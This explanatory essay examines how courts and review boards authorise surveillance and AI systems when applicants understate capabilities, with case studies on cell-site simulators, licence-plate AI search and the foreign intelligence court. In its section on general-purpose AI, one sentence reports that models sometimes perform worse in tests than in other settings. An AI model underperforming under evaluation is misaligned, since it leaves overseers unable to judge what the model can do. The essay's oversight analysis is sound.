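# How oversight bodies can authorise AI systems when applicants understate what the systems can do

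## What an authorisation category decides and how an application can understate a system

Many technologies need approval from an oversight body, such as a court, regulator or review board, before anyone may use or sell them. Police apply to a court to record the numbers a suspect dials, and a company applies to a regulator to sell a new medical implant. In some American cities, a police department that wants new cameras has to take the plan to a civilian board and then to the city council. The applicant is whoever asks for approval, which may be the system's developer, a vendor, or an agency that wants to use it.

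An oversight body usually places a new system in an authorisation category rather than judging it from first principles. The category is a legal class of tool or use that determines the standard of review and the duties that apply. Because the body usually relies on the applicant's own description, an applicant can change which rules apply by describing the system as less capable than it is. An understatement is an account that leaves the oversight body believing a system does less than it can, whether through falsehood, omission or choice of label, and whether or not anyone intended it. A system's capability is what it can do in the configuration under review, including functions that are switched off but that somebody can switch on.

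### What the category fixes

Oversight bodies use categories because they receive too many applications to invent a standard for each. Categories also let applicants know in advance what they will have to show. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes according to how much control each needs to be safe and effective. The class determines what kind of application the maker must file, as the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* explains. Within set limits, an elastic bandage can be sold without first notifying the FDA. A Class III device needs premarket approval, the most stringent route. To get it, the maker must supply valid scientific evidence giving reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, according to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*.

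Surveillance law also ties the level of scrutiny to the category, with a larger gap between levels. A pen register was originally a device that recorded the numbers a telephone dialled. In US law it is now a category of surveillance that courts approve on a lower standard than a search warrant. For a warrant, an officer swears to particular facts and a magistrate decides independently whether they amount to probable cause. For a pen register, under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the applicant gives a name and an agency and certifies that the information likely to result is relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. The court "shall" issue the order once it finds that the applicant has made that certification. The judge does not assess whether the information is relevant, and the statute's list of what an application must contain does not include a description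 of the device.

The category also determines which rules apply after approval. A pen-register order lasts at most sixty days, and the agency must submit a new application to extend it. If the agency installs its own device on a provider's packet-switched network, the kind that carries internet traffic, it must record who used the device, how they configured it, any later modification and what it collected. The court receives this record within thirty days after the order ends, so it can help a judge check compliance but not decide whether to approve the order.

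The greater the difference in requirements between two categories, the more an applicant gains from being placed in the less demanding one. US police, for example, obtained pen-register orders for cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones transmit their identifiers. The European Union's AI Act creates a comparable difference by imposing its strictest duties, short of prohibition, on "high-risk" systems.

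### Why the applicant's description carries so much weight

Much of this review is ex parte, meaning that the oversight body hears only from the applicant before deciding. The U.S. Supreme Court described the weaknesses of such review in *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 ruling on false statements in warrant applications. Police cannot warn the target of a search, who might destroy the evidence, so nobody argues the other side. The magistrate does not know the facts that might contradict the officer and often has to hurry. The Court concluded that such an inquiry "is likely to be less vigorous" than one in which two parties contest the facts.

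*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined how closely judges review warrant applications, using more than 33,000 that police filed through Utah's electronic system over three years. Judges eventually approved 98% of them, and over 93% on first submission. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one application in ten within a minute of opening it. Electronic filing probably did not cause the short reviews, since researchers who watched 84 warrant proceedings for a 1985 study recorded a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.

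KSL NewsRadio (2026) reported that members of the Utah judiciary dispute the conclusions. The approval rate proves little by itself, because officers who know the standard will mostly file applications that meet it. The review times are harder to dismiss. In three minutes, a judge may be able to check that a familiar kind of description meets a familiar test, but not whether the description is accurate. A judge with only the officer's papers would struggle to establish that even in three hours.

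Public review boards hear from more people, but they also depend on the documents they are given. In Berkeley, California, the Police Accountability Board, a civilian board that advises the city council on police technology, received a surveillance vendor's master contract less than 27 hours before the meeting where it had to consider the contract. The board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) lists several contract terms that the police department had not disclosed in any of its reports on the proposed purchases.

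A reviewer cannot always tell from an applicant's silence that a system has been understated. Economists argue that when sellers can prove quality at no cost, those with good products will do so and buyers will treat silence as a bad sign. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on how people choose among AI systems of hidden quality, notes that this often fails in practice because sellers disclose selectively and hide unfavourable information. The paper is about consumers, and vendors' incentives partly reverse when they deal with a regulator, since a vendor who emphasises capability to customers may have reason to understate it in an application. The theory also assumes that the reader knows there is something to disclose, and a reviewer assessing a new kind of system often does not.

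### The city camera example

Suppose a city's police department runs fixed cameras that read licence plates, which the city's review board approved some years ago. The board's category for plate readers requires a short application and a yearly report, while its category for tools that identify or follow people requires a public hearing, evidence of accuracy and regular audits. The department now asks the board to approve "updated licence-plate reader software". Its application truthfully gives the purpose as finding stolen cars and vehicles linked to serious crimes.

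The update has two more functions. An officer can type a description of a person, such as their clothing, and receive matching images from all the cameras. The software can also join sightings from different cameras into a record of where a person or vehicle went. The vendor delivers the software with both functions off, and an administrator can turn them on. The department mentions neither in its application. The board does not know whether someone left them out on purpose or copied the product name from the vendor's quotation.

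Each part of this has a real counterpart. Flock Safety runs a network of cameras that record the plates and other characteristics of passing vehicles, and thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search it, according to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026). The public usually pictures such cameras the way the City of Columbia, Missouri's *Flock Safety Cameras* describes them to residents, as recording plates and details such as make, model and colour, but not identifiable images of people. In August 2025 the company announced natural-language search for its police products, which Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) described as an update. Using search records, 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported that police have since used such searches at least hundreds of times to look for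 people, with phrases like "person on skateboard", sometimes across many hundreds of cameras. Only some of the company's cameras can do this, so Columbia's description may well be accurate for its own.

The missing functions matter legally as well as practically. US federal courts have generally rejected constitutional challenges to plate readers, but the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) quotes a district judge who doubted whether that result would hold once police link the images to a larger network or enhance them with AI. The invented department left out roughly these two functions.

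### Four forms of understatement

The plainest way to understate a system is to make a false statement about it, as the department would if it wrote that the software cannot search for people. In the best-known industrial case, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived a group at the US aviation regulator about the speed range in which some of the 737 MAX's flight-control software could operate, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The group decided how much training pilots needed, and in its agreement with Boeing, the Department of Justice described the resulting decision as resting on "incomplete and inaccurate information". A false statement at least makes a definite claim, so a tester can check it and a prosecutor can quote it.

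An omission leaves out a fact that the oversight body asked for, or one that the rest of the account needs to be accurate. Suppose the board's form asks for a list of search functions and the department lists plate, make and colour. If the system has other search functions, the list is wrong even though every item on it is true. Berkeley's ordinance requires a police report on a proposed purchase to address whether any third party may have access to the data or a right to sell or share it. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board found that the department's report on a programme of private camera feeds did not address the vendor's rights at all, although the contract gave the vendor a perpetual licence to use anonymised data.

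An applicant can also understate what a new tool does by giving it an old label, which relies on the reviewer's own assumptions. A board member who reads "licence-plate reader" remembers the cameras the board approved before and assumes the new system does the same things. The word "updated" reinforces this assumption because it suggests better performance at the same task. The label accurately describes part of the system, so there is no false statement for anyone to disprove.

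The last form of understatement is to describe the planned use without describing what the system can do. "Officers will use the software to find stolen cars" may be an honest and complete account of the plan, but the board cannot learn from it what officers could do with the software next year under a different chief. Such a description can comply fully with the rules, because many regimes classify a system by its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider states in its instructions, contracts, technical documents and marketing. It differs from an omission because nobody asked the applicant what the system can do. A statement of purpose is still useful, because the board could not learn from a list of functions alone which ones anyone intends to use, or why.

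An application can combine these forms. The invented one makes no false statement, but it uses an old label and its account of use is incomplete. Whether a law covers this combination depends on the law's wording. Under *Chapter XII* of the EU AI Act, authorities may fine a company for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). "Misleading" probably covers a label. But this fine applies to information that a company supplies in reply to a request, so it is of little help to an authority that never asks about other functions.

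### Concealment, honest misfit and reasons for saying little

In *Franks* the U.S. Supreme Court allowed defendants to challenge a warrant over a deliberate falsehood or reckless disregard for the truth, but not over negligence or an innocent mistake. Under this rule, an officer's statement is "truthful" if the officer believes it or appropriately accepts it as true. The Court conceded that this leaves a broad range of cases in which the magistrate is the citizen's only protection. The rule is a sensible way to decide whom to punish and when to exclude evidence. It does not settle whether an oversight body knew what it was approving, because a sincere but ignorant official can mislead the body as badly as a liar can.

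Some applicants understate a system honestly, because no category fits it and they pick the nearest one. If a city's rules cover only plate readers and live video, a department would have to file description search under one of those. Regulators can make it easier to describe such systems accurately. Under the FDA's De Novo process, the maker of a novel device can ask for a new classification instead of forcing the device into an existing one, if ordinary controls would make it reasonably safe and effective.

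To tell misfit from concealment, a board usually has to look at what the applicant tells other people. An applicant with an honest misfit has little reason to hide it and may well complain about it. Suspicion is more reasonable when the sales material describes more capabilities than the application does. Flock Safety's product page *Flock FreeForm* advertises plain-language search that joins video and plate-reader evidence with shared access to cameras across agencies. If the vendor in the invented case had a page like that, the board could fairly ask why none of it appeared in the application. Even then, the official who filled in the form might never have read the page.

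Applicants also have respectable reasons to be brief. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, accept that AI companies may limit what they publish about training data to protect intellectual property, competitive position and the security of their models, but add that withholding this information can also conceal problematic practices. Police worry that suspects will learn how to avoid a tool. Where courts have not decided whether a function changes the legal answer, a cautious lawyer may advise against volunteering it. The first two reasons may justify keeping details from the public, but not from the oversight body, which can often read them in confidence. Agencies already deliver the pen-register record to the court under seal, for example. Unclear law is, if anything, a reason to tell the body more, because it may have to decide the question.

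### Why general-purpose AI makes this harder

A traditional plate reader does one job, so describing that job covers nearly all of what the machine can do. General-purpose AI systems can do many tasks, so an accurate description of one use may cover only a small fraction of what the system can do. For example, with search by written description, an officer can switch from searching for cars to searching for people by typing a different phrase. Bengio and colleagues observe that deployment across many sectors makes it difficult even for developers to track all the applications a model supports, and very difficult to test them all beforehand.

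Approving systems separately can also hide what they can do together. Berkeley's police had or wanted licence plate readers, fixed cameras, private camera feeds and drones, all on one company's platform. Together these would let an operator identify a car, pull up footage of the surrounding area and send a drone after the car. The city had evaluated each programme individually, and the Berkeley Police Accountability Board knew of no assessment of the combined system.

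An application that was accurate when filed can become an understatement if the system later changes. Developers now improve models largely through techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power when it answers, so a product can gain abilities while its name and hardware stay the same. The contract before Berkeley's council allowed the vendor to make any upgrades it thought necessary to stay competitive, without the city's consent. The board linked that clause to events in nearby Mountain View, where police discovered that the vendor had enabled a statewide search feature on 29 of their 30 cameras without telling them.

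Finally, the people deciding seldom know the most about the system. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this stays private. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they have released. Outsiders can hardly reproduce the work to check it, because building a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But Bengio and colleagues report that even developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and that models sometimes perform worse in tests than they do elsewhere. An honest developer may therefore understate a system because it has not yet found out what the system can do. In the city camera example, information passes from the model's developer to the camera vendor, then to the police department and finally to the board, so the applicant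 who signs the form may know little more about the software than the people reviewing it.

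## How courts approved cell-site simulators as pen registers

US law-enforcement agencies have used cell-site simulators or their forerunners since the 1990s. When they asked a court for permission, they often applied for a pen-register order, and judges signed without learning what equipment the officers planned to use. Court files, contracts and testimony that came out years later show how this happened.

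### What the device does

A mobile phone periodically registers with the nearest cell site (the antenna on a phone mast), even when nobody is using it, so that its carrier's network knows where to send calls and texts. This produces location data, which police can demand from the carrier. Pell and Soghoian (2013) explain in *A Lot More Than a Pen Register, and Less Than a Wiretap* that police can use a cell-site simulator to get this data without the carrier. Stephanie Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Christopher Soghoian was then a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against warrantless surveillance.

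An officer can carry the simulator or mount it in a vehicle or on a drone. It imitates one of the carrier's masts, with a stronger signal than the real ones nearby, and phones in range send it their unique serial numbers. If police know which phone they want, they get its serial number from the carrier, and the simulator picks out that number and measures the direction and strength of the phone's signal. If they know the person but not the phone, they run the simulator in several places where the person goes and look for the serial number that appears repeatedly.

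*State of Maryland v. Kerron Andrews* (Leahy, 2016), a decision of Maryland's intermediate appeals court, reproduces the testimony of John Haley, a Baltimore detective who operated a cell-site simulator called Hailstorm. Its display showed the phone's direction as an hour on a clock face and its signal strength as a number. Haley could use these readings to get within about 20 yards of the phone. The device could find a phone in somebody's pocket inside a house, but not during a call, because the phone was then already connected to the real network.

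A pen register is passive and records nothing until somebody uses the phone. It produces a list of numbers for one line and does not show where a mobile phone is. A cell-site simulator, by contrast, makes the phone transmit and locates it, and also collects serial numbers from every other phone in range. Pell and Soghoian cite a press estimate that the range can be a mile or more.

Some simulators can also intercept communications. The 2008 price list of Harris Corporation, the manufacturer of the best-known model, included optional software for this. Pell and Soghoian found no public evidence of how much police used that function, if at all.

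### The two legal standards

Applications for pen registers usually also cover "trap and trace" devices, which record the numbers of incoming calls. The table compares the federal standard for both with the standard for a search warrant.

| | Pen-register order | Search warrant |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant supplies | A certification that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing investigation | Sworn facts that show probable cause |
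| What the judge decides | Whether the applicant has made the certification | Whether the facts amount to probable cause |
| What the document identifies | The phone line or similar identifier | The place to search and the things to seize |
| What police may collect | Dialling, routing, addressing and signalling information, but no content | Whatever the warrant describes |

One federal appeals court has described the judge's role in approving trap-and-trace devices as "ministerial in nature". The judge has no larger role when an officer presents a cell-site simulator as a pen register.

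A 1994 law on phone companies' duties bars police from obtaining a subscriber's location "solely" under pen-register authority, but does not specify what authority would be enough. From at least 2005, the Justice Department had agents combine a pen-register order with a second type of court order when they tracked phones through a carrier. For equipment that agents operated themselves, its 2005 guidance called for a pen-register order alone, according to Pell and Soghoian. Agents therefore needed less legal authority to use the method that also swept in bystanders' phones.

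### From the 1995 opinion to the 2012 refusal

In 1995, agents in Orange County, California, asked a federal magistrate judge for permission to use a "digital analyzer" to identify the phones that five suspects were using. The device, a forerunner of the cell-site simulator, only listened to signals passing between phones and masts. Magistrate Judge Edwards knew what the device was and what it would do, and denied the application because the agents did not need an order. The pen-register statute then covered only devices attached to a telephone line, and the analyzer would not be attached to one. Edwards also saw no constitutional obstacle, because the Supreme Court had held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial.

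Edwards was uneasy that the analyzer could pick up signals from the phones of people who had nothing to do with the case, and that agents would not have to keep records or report its use to Congress. But the ruling left them free to use it. By 1997 the Justice Department's published position was that neither the Constitution nor any statute prevented such use, although it still advised prosecutors to seek an order as a precaution.

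The 1995 case suggests that disclosure alone does not ensure oversight. The judge understood the device and saw the risks, but no authorisation category fitted it, so there was no supervision at all.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 widened the definition of a pen register to include "signaling information" and devices not attached to a phone line. By 2005 the Justice Department read the new wording as covering all non-content information passing between a phone and a cell tower, and it told prosecutors to get a pen-register order whenever agents collected such information directly. On paper this tightened the rules, since agents had previously needed no order.

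A court order does not help much, however, if the judge cannot tell what device it will be used for. In May 2011 Miranda Kane, of the US Attorney's office in Northern California, wrote to the office's criminal prosecutors about a "box that simulates a cell tower", which agents could place in a van. The district's magistrate judges had already questioned whether a pen-register order was enough to authorise its use. Kane reported that many agents were still using it "although the pen register application does not make that explicit". She urged her colleagues to be "consistent and forthright" with the judges.

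The ACLU of Northern California obtained the email through a lawsuit. Lye (2013) published extracts in *DOJ Emails Show Feds Were Less Than "Explicit" With Judges* the day before she argued for excluding simulator evidence in an Arizona case. She presents the email as proof of a widespread practice of withholding information. The email alone supports a narrower claim, because Kane was describing one district and trying to correct what she had found there. At the Arizona hearing, though, a government lawyer called use of the devices "a very common practice" and said that the FBI obtained authorisation in many parts of the country through trap-and-trace orders. Lye's account does not establish how many of the applications for those orders described the device.

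In 2012, federal drug agents were following a suspect who had switched to a phone they could not identify. They applied to Magistrate Judge Owsley in southern Texas for a pen-register order to detect signals from phones near the suspect, using a standard application that the Justice Department had approved. Owsley asked about the equipment at a hearing, and the lead agent said it was known as a stingray.

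Owsley refused the order. The agents had not adequately explained the technology or said how many places they would use it in, for how long, or what they would do with data from other people's phones. In Owsley's view, neither the agent nor the prosecutor understood the device, and they "seemed to have some discomfort in trying to explain it". The legal ground for the refusal was that the statute, as Owsley read it, required a phone number or similar identifier, and the agents wanted the device because they did not have one. That reasoning would not apply to an officer who already had the number and only wanted the phone's location.

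At a Yale symposium the following year, Owsley said he might have missed similar applications earlier because they looked essentially like ordinary pen-register applications. Pell and Soghoian cite a case that reached a federal appeals court in 2007 as an example of how well the pen-register label could hide a simulator. Neither the trial court nor the appeals court mentioned a simulator in its opinion. The main sign that agents had used one is that the Justice Department released a copy of an opinion in the case when Soghoian requested records about StingRays.

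### Tacoma

Judges in Tacoma, Washington, learned about the police's simulator from journalists. In August 2014 the Associated Press (2014) relayed a report by the local News Tribune that the city's police appeared to have had one since 2008. Ronald Culpepper, the presiding judge of the county's Superior Court, said he had no objection to police using it "wisely and within limits", but was concerned about sweeping up information from a whole neighbourhood. As far as he knew, police had never mentioned a Stingray when they applied for pen-register orders, according to Reason's *Tacoma PD Joins the Ranks of Police Agencies Concealing Use of Cellphone Trackers*. The News Tribune spent thousands of dollars to unseal court files, which confirmed that police had not been telling the judges about the simulator, according to IRE (2025), an association of investigative journalists.

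The ACLU of Washington (2021), which later sued the city over its records, reported that police had used the device hundreds of times, sometimes for other cities and counties.

The city council was not much better informed than the judges. It had authorised funds that apparently paid for an equipment update in 2013, but several members said afterwards that they did not know what they were buying. The city manager believed the police had "adequately briefed" them, although he said he did not know the specifics of the purchase himself. The county's judges later required officers to disclose any planned use of the device, as SC Media's *'Stingray' requirement approved in Washington* reported, and the state legislature passed a warrant requirement in 2015.

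### The Baltimore application

Baltimore police used cell-site simulators more than 4,300 times from 2007 onward. The public record of one use, in May 2014, is unusually full and includes the application.

Detective Michael Spinnato had a warrant to arrest Kerron Andrews, whom police had charged with attempted murder after a shooting. He had a phone number but could not find Andrews at any known address. Spinnato (2014), in *In the Matter of an Application of the State of Maryland*, asked the city's Circuit Court to authorise a "Pen Register \ Trap & Trace and Cellular Tracking Device" for sixty days, without geographical limits. The judge was therefore given the words "Cellular Tracking Device", but in the same sentence Spinnato described the device as something that registers the telephone numbers dialled to or from the phone, which is what a pen register does.

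Spinnato also certified that the police would find Andrews "by learning the numbers, locations and subscribers" of the telephone numbers in contact with his phone.

Most of the remaining pages concerned phone companies. Spinnato listed the carriers and asked the court to make them hand over subscriber records, call histories, equipment serial numbers and cell-site data. He named several location tools, including GPS tracking and a "Real Time Tracking Tool", but not Hailstorm. The closest reference was a clause that would let the police use "technical devices or equipment" and "initiate a signal" to locate the phone on the carrier's network or by other available reference points. A reader who already knew about simulators might recognise one in that clause, but others would probably read it as another request for the carrier's help, especially since the same words appear again a few lines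 later with the carrier sending the signal.

Judge Barry Williams signed the order on 5 May. Andrews's carrier, Sprint, supplied coordinates that located the phone only to within 200 to 1,600 metres, which led officers to a group of about 30 to 35 apartments. Haley arrived with the Hailstorm and traced the phone to one address. A woman let the officers in, and they found Andrews on a couch with the phone in his pocket. They then obtained a search warrant for the home and found a gun in the couch cushions.

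The defence took about a year to learn how the police had done this. In January 2015 prosecutors replied to a direct request by saying they had no information about the method. In May one of them mentioned a stingray in an email, and in June Haley explained the device under questioning.

The appeals court first found that the pen-register statute did not cover Hailstorm. The statute covers recording information that a phone transmits, but Hailstorm starts the exchange itself and then traces the phone's reply. The state argued that the order was still equivalent to a warrant because Williams had found "probable cause". Leahy concluded that Williams had used the term only to find that the information was likely to be relevant to an investigation, which is the ordinary test for a pen-register order.

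The court noted that neither the application nor the order identified Hailstorm or gave even a rudimentary description of the technology. Spinnato had not set a geographical limit, explained what police would do with the information, or disclosed that the device might capture serial numbers from the phones of innocent people nearby. Williams was entitled to expect a list of phone numbers, Leahy wrote, "not a real-time fix on his location". The court held that police need a warrant, or a special order based on probable cause, with enough information about the technology for a judge to set sensible limits on it. It also excluded the gun from evidence. Maryland's highest court was more lenient in a later Baltimore case, *State v. Copes*.

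Maryland's lawyers thought this was unfair to the police. In *Brief of Appellant*, Frosh and Taylor pointed out that Maryland had no statute on simulators in 2014, so the detectives had used the closest one available. They doubted that anyone could read eleven typed pages and miss that the police wanted to find a phone by its signals. They added that no rule required technical details, and that Williams could have asked any questions he had or refused to sign.

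They have a point about the purpose, since Spinnato wrote openly that he wanted to track the phone and arrest Andrews. But Williams could have understood that and still assumed that Sprint would do the tracking. The suggestion that he should have asked is less persuasive. Owsley got an answer by asking, but a judge has to suspect that there is another device before asking about it, and the application gave Williams little reason to suspect one.

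### The non-disclosure agreements

Spinnato may not have been free to write much more than he did. In August 2011 Baltimore's chief prosecutor had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the FBI, as a condition of the police department's purchase of equipment from Harris. Police and prosecutors could use evidence that the equipment produced, but without the FBI's written approval they could not give any information about the equipment, including its capabilities, in a warrant application, an affidavit or testimony. The ban applied even when a court ordered disclosure.

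If a court ordered disclosure, they had to notify the FBI immediately so that it could intervene. If the FBI asked, prosecutors had to seek dismissal of the case rather than reveal anything. The Milwaukee police chief's 2013 agreement with the FBI also provided for dropping cases.

The stated aim was to keep the technology available to law enforcement by protecting it from "potential compromise". That is a reasonable ground for keeping technical details out of newspapers, but the agreement did not distinguish between telling a newspaper and telling a judge. Spinnato had asked the court to seal his application, so he could have described the device to Williams without making the description public, though a defendant might have obtained it later. Police elsewhere also kept the technology secret in their paperwork. Reason reprints a police message whose writer says officers credited locations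 found with such technology to "a confidential source".

A court has to know how a search works to decide whether it is reasonable, and Leahy concluded that such a broad ban "prevents the court from exercising its fundamental duties". Leahy also suggested that police sought a pen-register order instead of a warrant because of the agreement. This is an inference, since the opinion cites no testimony about the officers' reasons, but it fits the agreement's terms. Blaming the detective who signed the form would miss much of the problem, because another agency had already decided what he could tell the court.

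### The case for the government's reading

Federal lawyers had respectable reasons for treating simulators as pen registers. US surveillance law distinguishes sharply between the content of a communication and the information used to route it. Agents need a wiretap order to listen to a call, but only a pen-register order to record the number. In *United States of America v. Damian Patrick*, the federal appeals judge Easterbrook (2016) quotes a 2015 policy in which the Justice Department said that its simulators "must be configured as pen registers" and could not collect calls, texts or data stored on the phone. Haley also testified that Hailstorm captured no calls or data.

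The wording of the statute also gives the government's reading some support. A serial number that a phone sends to a mast is plausibly "signaling information", and a congressional report on the 2001 amendment acknowledged that pen registers could collect information remotely. Pell and Soghoian object that no legislator would have foreseen this reading from the text, though they do not claim it is impossible.

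Frosh and Taylor went further and claimed that the device only waits for signals that phones send out anyway. This seems to conflict with the Justice Department's description, in which the simulator transmits first and the phones respond.

The argument about content is better, but it holds only when the simulator is configured not to intercept content. The Justice Department acknowledged this in its 2005 manual, which told agents to disable interception unless they had a wiretap order. That federal policy did not necessarily bind city police. A judge who does not know that the device exists cannot order anyone to keep interception off or check afterwards that they did. Even if the government was right to classify simulators as pen registers, the judge still needed a description of the device to decide whether it qualified.

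### United States v. Patrick

In November 2016, eight months after the Maryland ruling, a federal appeals court in Chicago considered whether it matters that police leave the device out of their application when they do get a warrant. Milwaukee police wanted Damian Patrick for violating his parole. They had one warrant to arrest him and a second to locate him using phone data, and their application for the second implied that the data would come from his phone company. They found him in a parked car with a gun, which his criminal record barred him from possessing. The prosecution revealed only during the appeal that police had used a simulator. Because the police had met the higher legal standard required for a warrant, the omission was almost the only issue left.

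Two of the three judges upheld the conviction. Easterbrook relied on *Dalia v. United States* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that a warrant need not specify exactly how police will carry it out. On that view, the Milwaukee officers did not have to disclose their method. Patrick was also in a public place when they found him, and they had grounds to arrest him before they started looking. "A fugitive cannot be picky about how he is run to ground," Easterbrook wrote. Other people whose phones the simulator had picked up might be able to sue for damages, but Patrick could not rely on their rights.

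The ruling is narrower than that sentence suggests. The government had conceded, for this case only, that using a simulator is a search. The majority did not decide whether that concession was correct or whether police need a warrant that authorises the method. It also did not decide whether police should have told the judge about the device, because it declined to exclude the gun "even if the police should have told the judge".

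Chief Judge Wood, dissenting from Easterbrook's opinion, replied that this court order did address method. It directed the phone company to "initiate a signal" to locate the phone, and it approved the release of the company's information. Wood read these words as limits, just as permission to search a house does not extend to the garage. The order's wording closely matches the Baltimore application, including the phrase "other reference points", which suggests that police forces were using a shared template.

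Wood conceded that if the simulator had gathered the same information in the same way as the phone company, there would be no problem, and the lack of candour might not be enough to make the search unconstitutional. But nobody had established what this simulator did or how the police had configured it. Wood noted that, with certain software, such devices can capture emails and texts and listen to calls, and would have sent the case back to establish how this one was used.

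Much of the disagreement depends on a factual question, whether a simulator collects more than the warrant already allows. If it doesn't, choosing it is a detail of execution and *Dalia* is a sensible guide, but if it does, the choice of device changes what the police are searching. A judge cannot answer that question without knowing the device's capabilities. The majority was content to leave such questions to a challenge after the search, but Patrick could bring one only because the use of the simulator came to light. According to Wood, the government admitted using it in response to a brief from outsiders to the case.

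### Why judges and legislators stayed uninformed

Pell and Soghoian start from the fact that police can use a simulator without involving the phone company. When police get data from the company, it knows they have done so, keeps a copy and can object if the demand is too broad. The only records of a simulator's use are the ones police keep themselves.

When the government applies for a pen register order, the judge hears only the government's side, and the order often stays sealed long after the investigation has ended. A person whom police track but never charge may never find out. The government can appeal if the judge refuses the order, but if the judge grants it, usually nobody can object. Pell and Soghoian take this point from Stephen Smith, a Texas magistrate judge, who wrote that such orders "all but vanish into a legal void". Because there are few appeals, there are few published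 rulings for legislators to notice.

Legislators could also learn little from their own statute. The Justice Department had stretched its definition of a pen register to cover a tool Congress had not contemplated, and no procedure required the department to tell Congress. Even a well-informed magistrate therefore had two poor options. Refusing an order because no statute applied could leave the police free to act without an order, as in 1995. Granting one as a precaution would give court approval to a technique Congress had never considered.

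This account perhaps understates what judges can do without Congress, since Owsley and the Northern California magistrates both raised the issue without its help. But judges could raise it only once they knew about the device, and elsewhere they learned of it from a newspaper investigation or a defence lawyer's questions. Pell and Soghoian wanted a more dependable source, so they proposed that Congress have the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, report regularly on the surveillance tools that police use and the legal authority that the government claims for them. When they wrote, they knew of only one public legislative hearing on simulators in the country, which Minnesota legislators had held in January 2014 after letters from the state's public safety commissioner failed to satisfy them.

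## How the US foreign intelligence court approved programmes and search tools on incomplete accounts

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which reviews intelligence surveillance mostly in secret, has approved several programmes on accounts that later proved wrong or incomplete. It did so even though its judges deal with the same few agencies every year, expect unusual technology and can order reports on how it works. Judges who signed pen-register orders for cell-site simulators lacked these advantages, since they saw one investigation at a time and seldom heard about the equipment again. Because the FISC approves whole programmes, each mistake affected far more people than a mistake in one warrant would.

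### How the court approves a programme

Congress created the court in 1978 to consider one target at a time. A judge decided whether there was probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and whether the target was likely to use the facility that the government wanted to monitor (Donohue, 2021). Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US phone and internet companies without a separate order for each person.

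Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications on certain subjects to the court each year. They attach written procedures for choosing targets, keeping and sharing what the agencies collect ("minimisation"), and searching it ("querying"). The court checks these procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, but does not approve individual targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the court must either approve the certification for up to a year or order the government to fix its shortcomings. Anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

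When Americans write to a target, the government collects those messages too. No judge has found grounds to monitor those Americans, so their protection depends largely on the rules about who may search the stored messages and why. The court reviews the written rules, then relies heavily on the government's own compliance reports to judge whether the agencies are likely to follow them.

A misleading description of a Section 702 search tool can affect every search that staff run with it for a year, whereas the misleading description of Baltimore's Hailstorm affected one manhunt and the phones nearby. The error can also carry over into later years. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), dated 18 March, the judge approved the targeting procedures because they were identical to ones the court had already approved. Relying on an earlier approval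 is a sensible use of a judge's time, but if that approval rested on a misunderstanding, the new one rests on it too.

The court explains its decisions more than most magistrates do. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, told a legal panel that its judges write opinions mainly about programmes such as Section 702 and that more of these opinions are now public, Law360 reported. The government has declassified enough of them to show what the court believed and when it learned it was wrong.

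### Three early programmes

According to the Federal Judicial Center, Congress added pen registers and business records to the court's jurisdiction in 1998. The government later used both categories to collect data in bulk.

The pen-register programme came first. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting internet metadata, such as the sender, recipient and time of an email, on the president's authority since 2001. In July 2004 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the collection under FISA's version of the pen-register law, which requires only that the information be relevant to an investigation. The government disclosed the scale of the collection, and Kollar-Kotelly knew that most of the data would concern people with no link to terrorism. She accepted the argument that analysts needed all of it to find the few people who had such a link. Her order listed the kinds of metadata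 the NSA could collect.

The NSA went beyond that list. In a later opinion, apparently from 2010, Judge John Bates found that the agency had continuously exceeded its authority while the orders were in force, and that "virtually every" record contained some data the court had not approved. The court had therefore understood the size of the programme but not what the equipment was collecting.

The government misdescribed to the court how the NSA searched records in the phone-records programme, which the court first approved in 2006 under the business-records provision. The NSA received records of most domestic calls (the numbers and times, but not the conversations) and was allowed to search them only for numbers that it had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. It also kept an "alert list" of numbers, which its computers compared with each day's new records. The government told the court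 that every number on the list had met the standard. In January 2009 it admitted that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers had.

NSA officials said some staff had thought the court's restriction covered only "archived" data, not records still arriving. Judge Reggie Walton replied in March 2009 that this reading "strains credulity". He found that the government had repeatedly described the process inaccurately to the court and that the privacy safeguards had "never functioned effectively". For the next six months, the NSA needed the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies.

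The NSA also told Walton, more plausibly, that nobody at the agency had a complete technical understanding of the system. The lawyers who wrote to the court relied on descriptions of the software from colleagues who used the same words in different senses.

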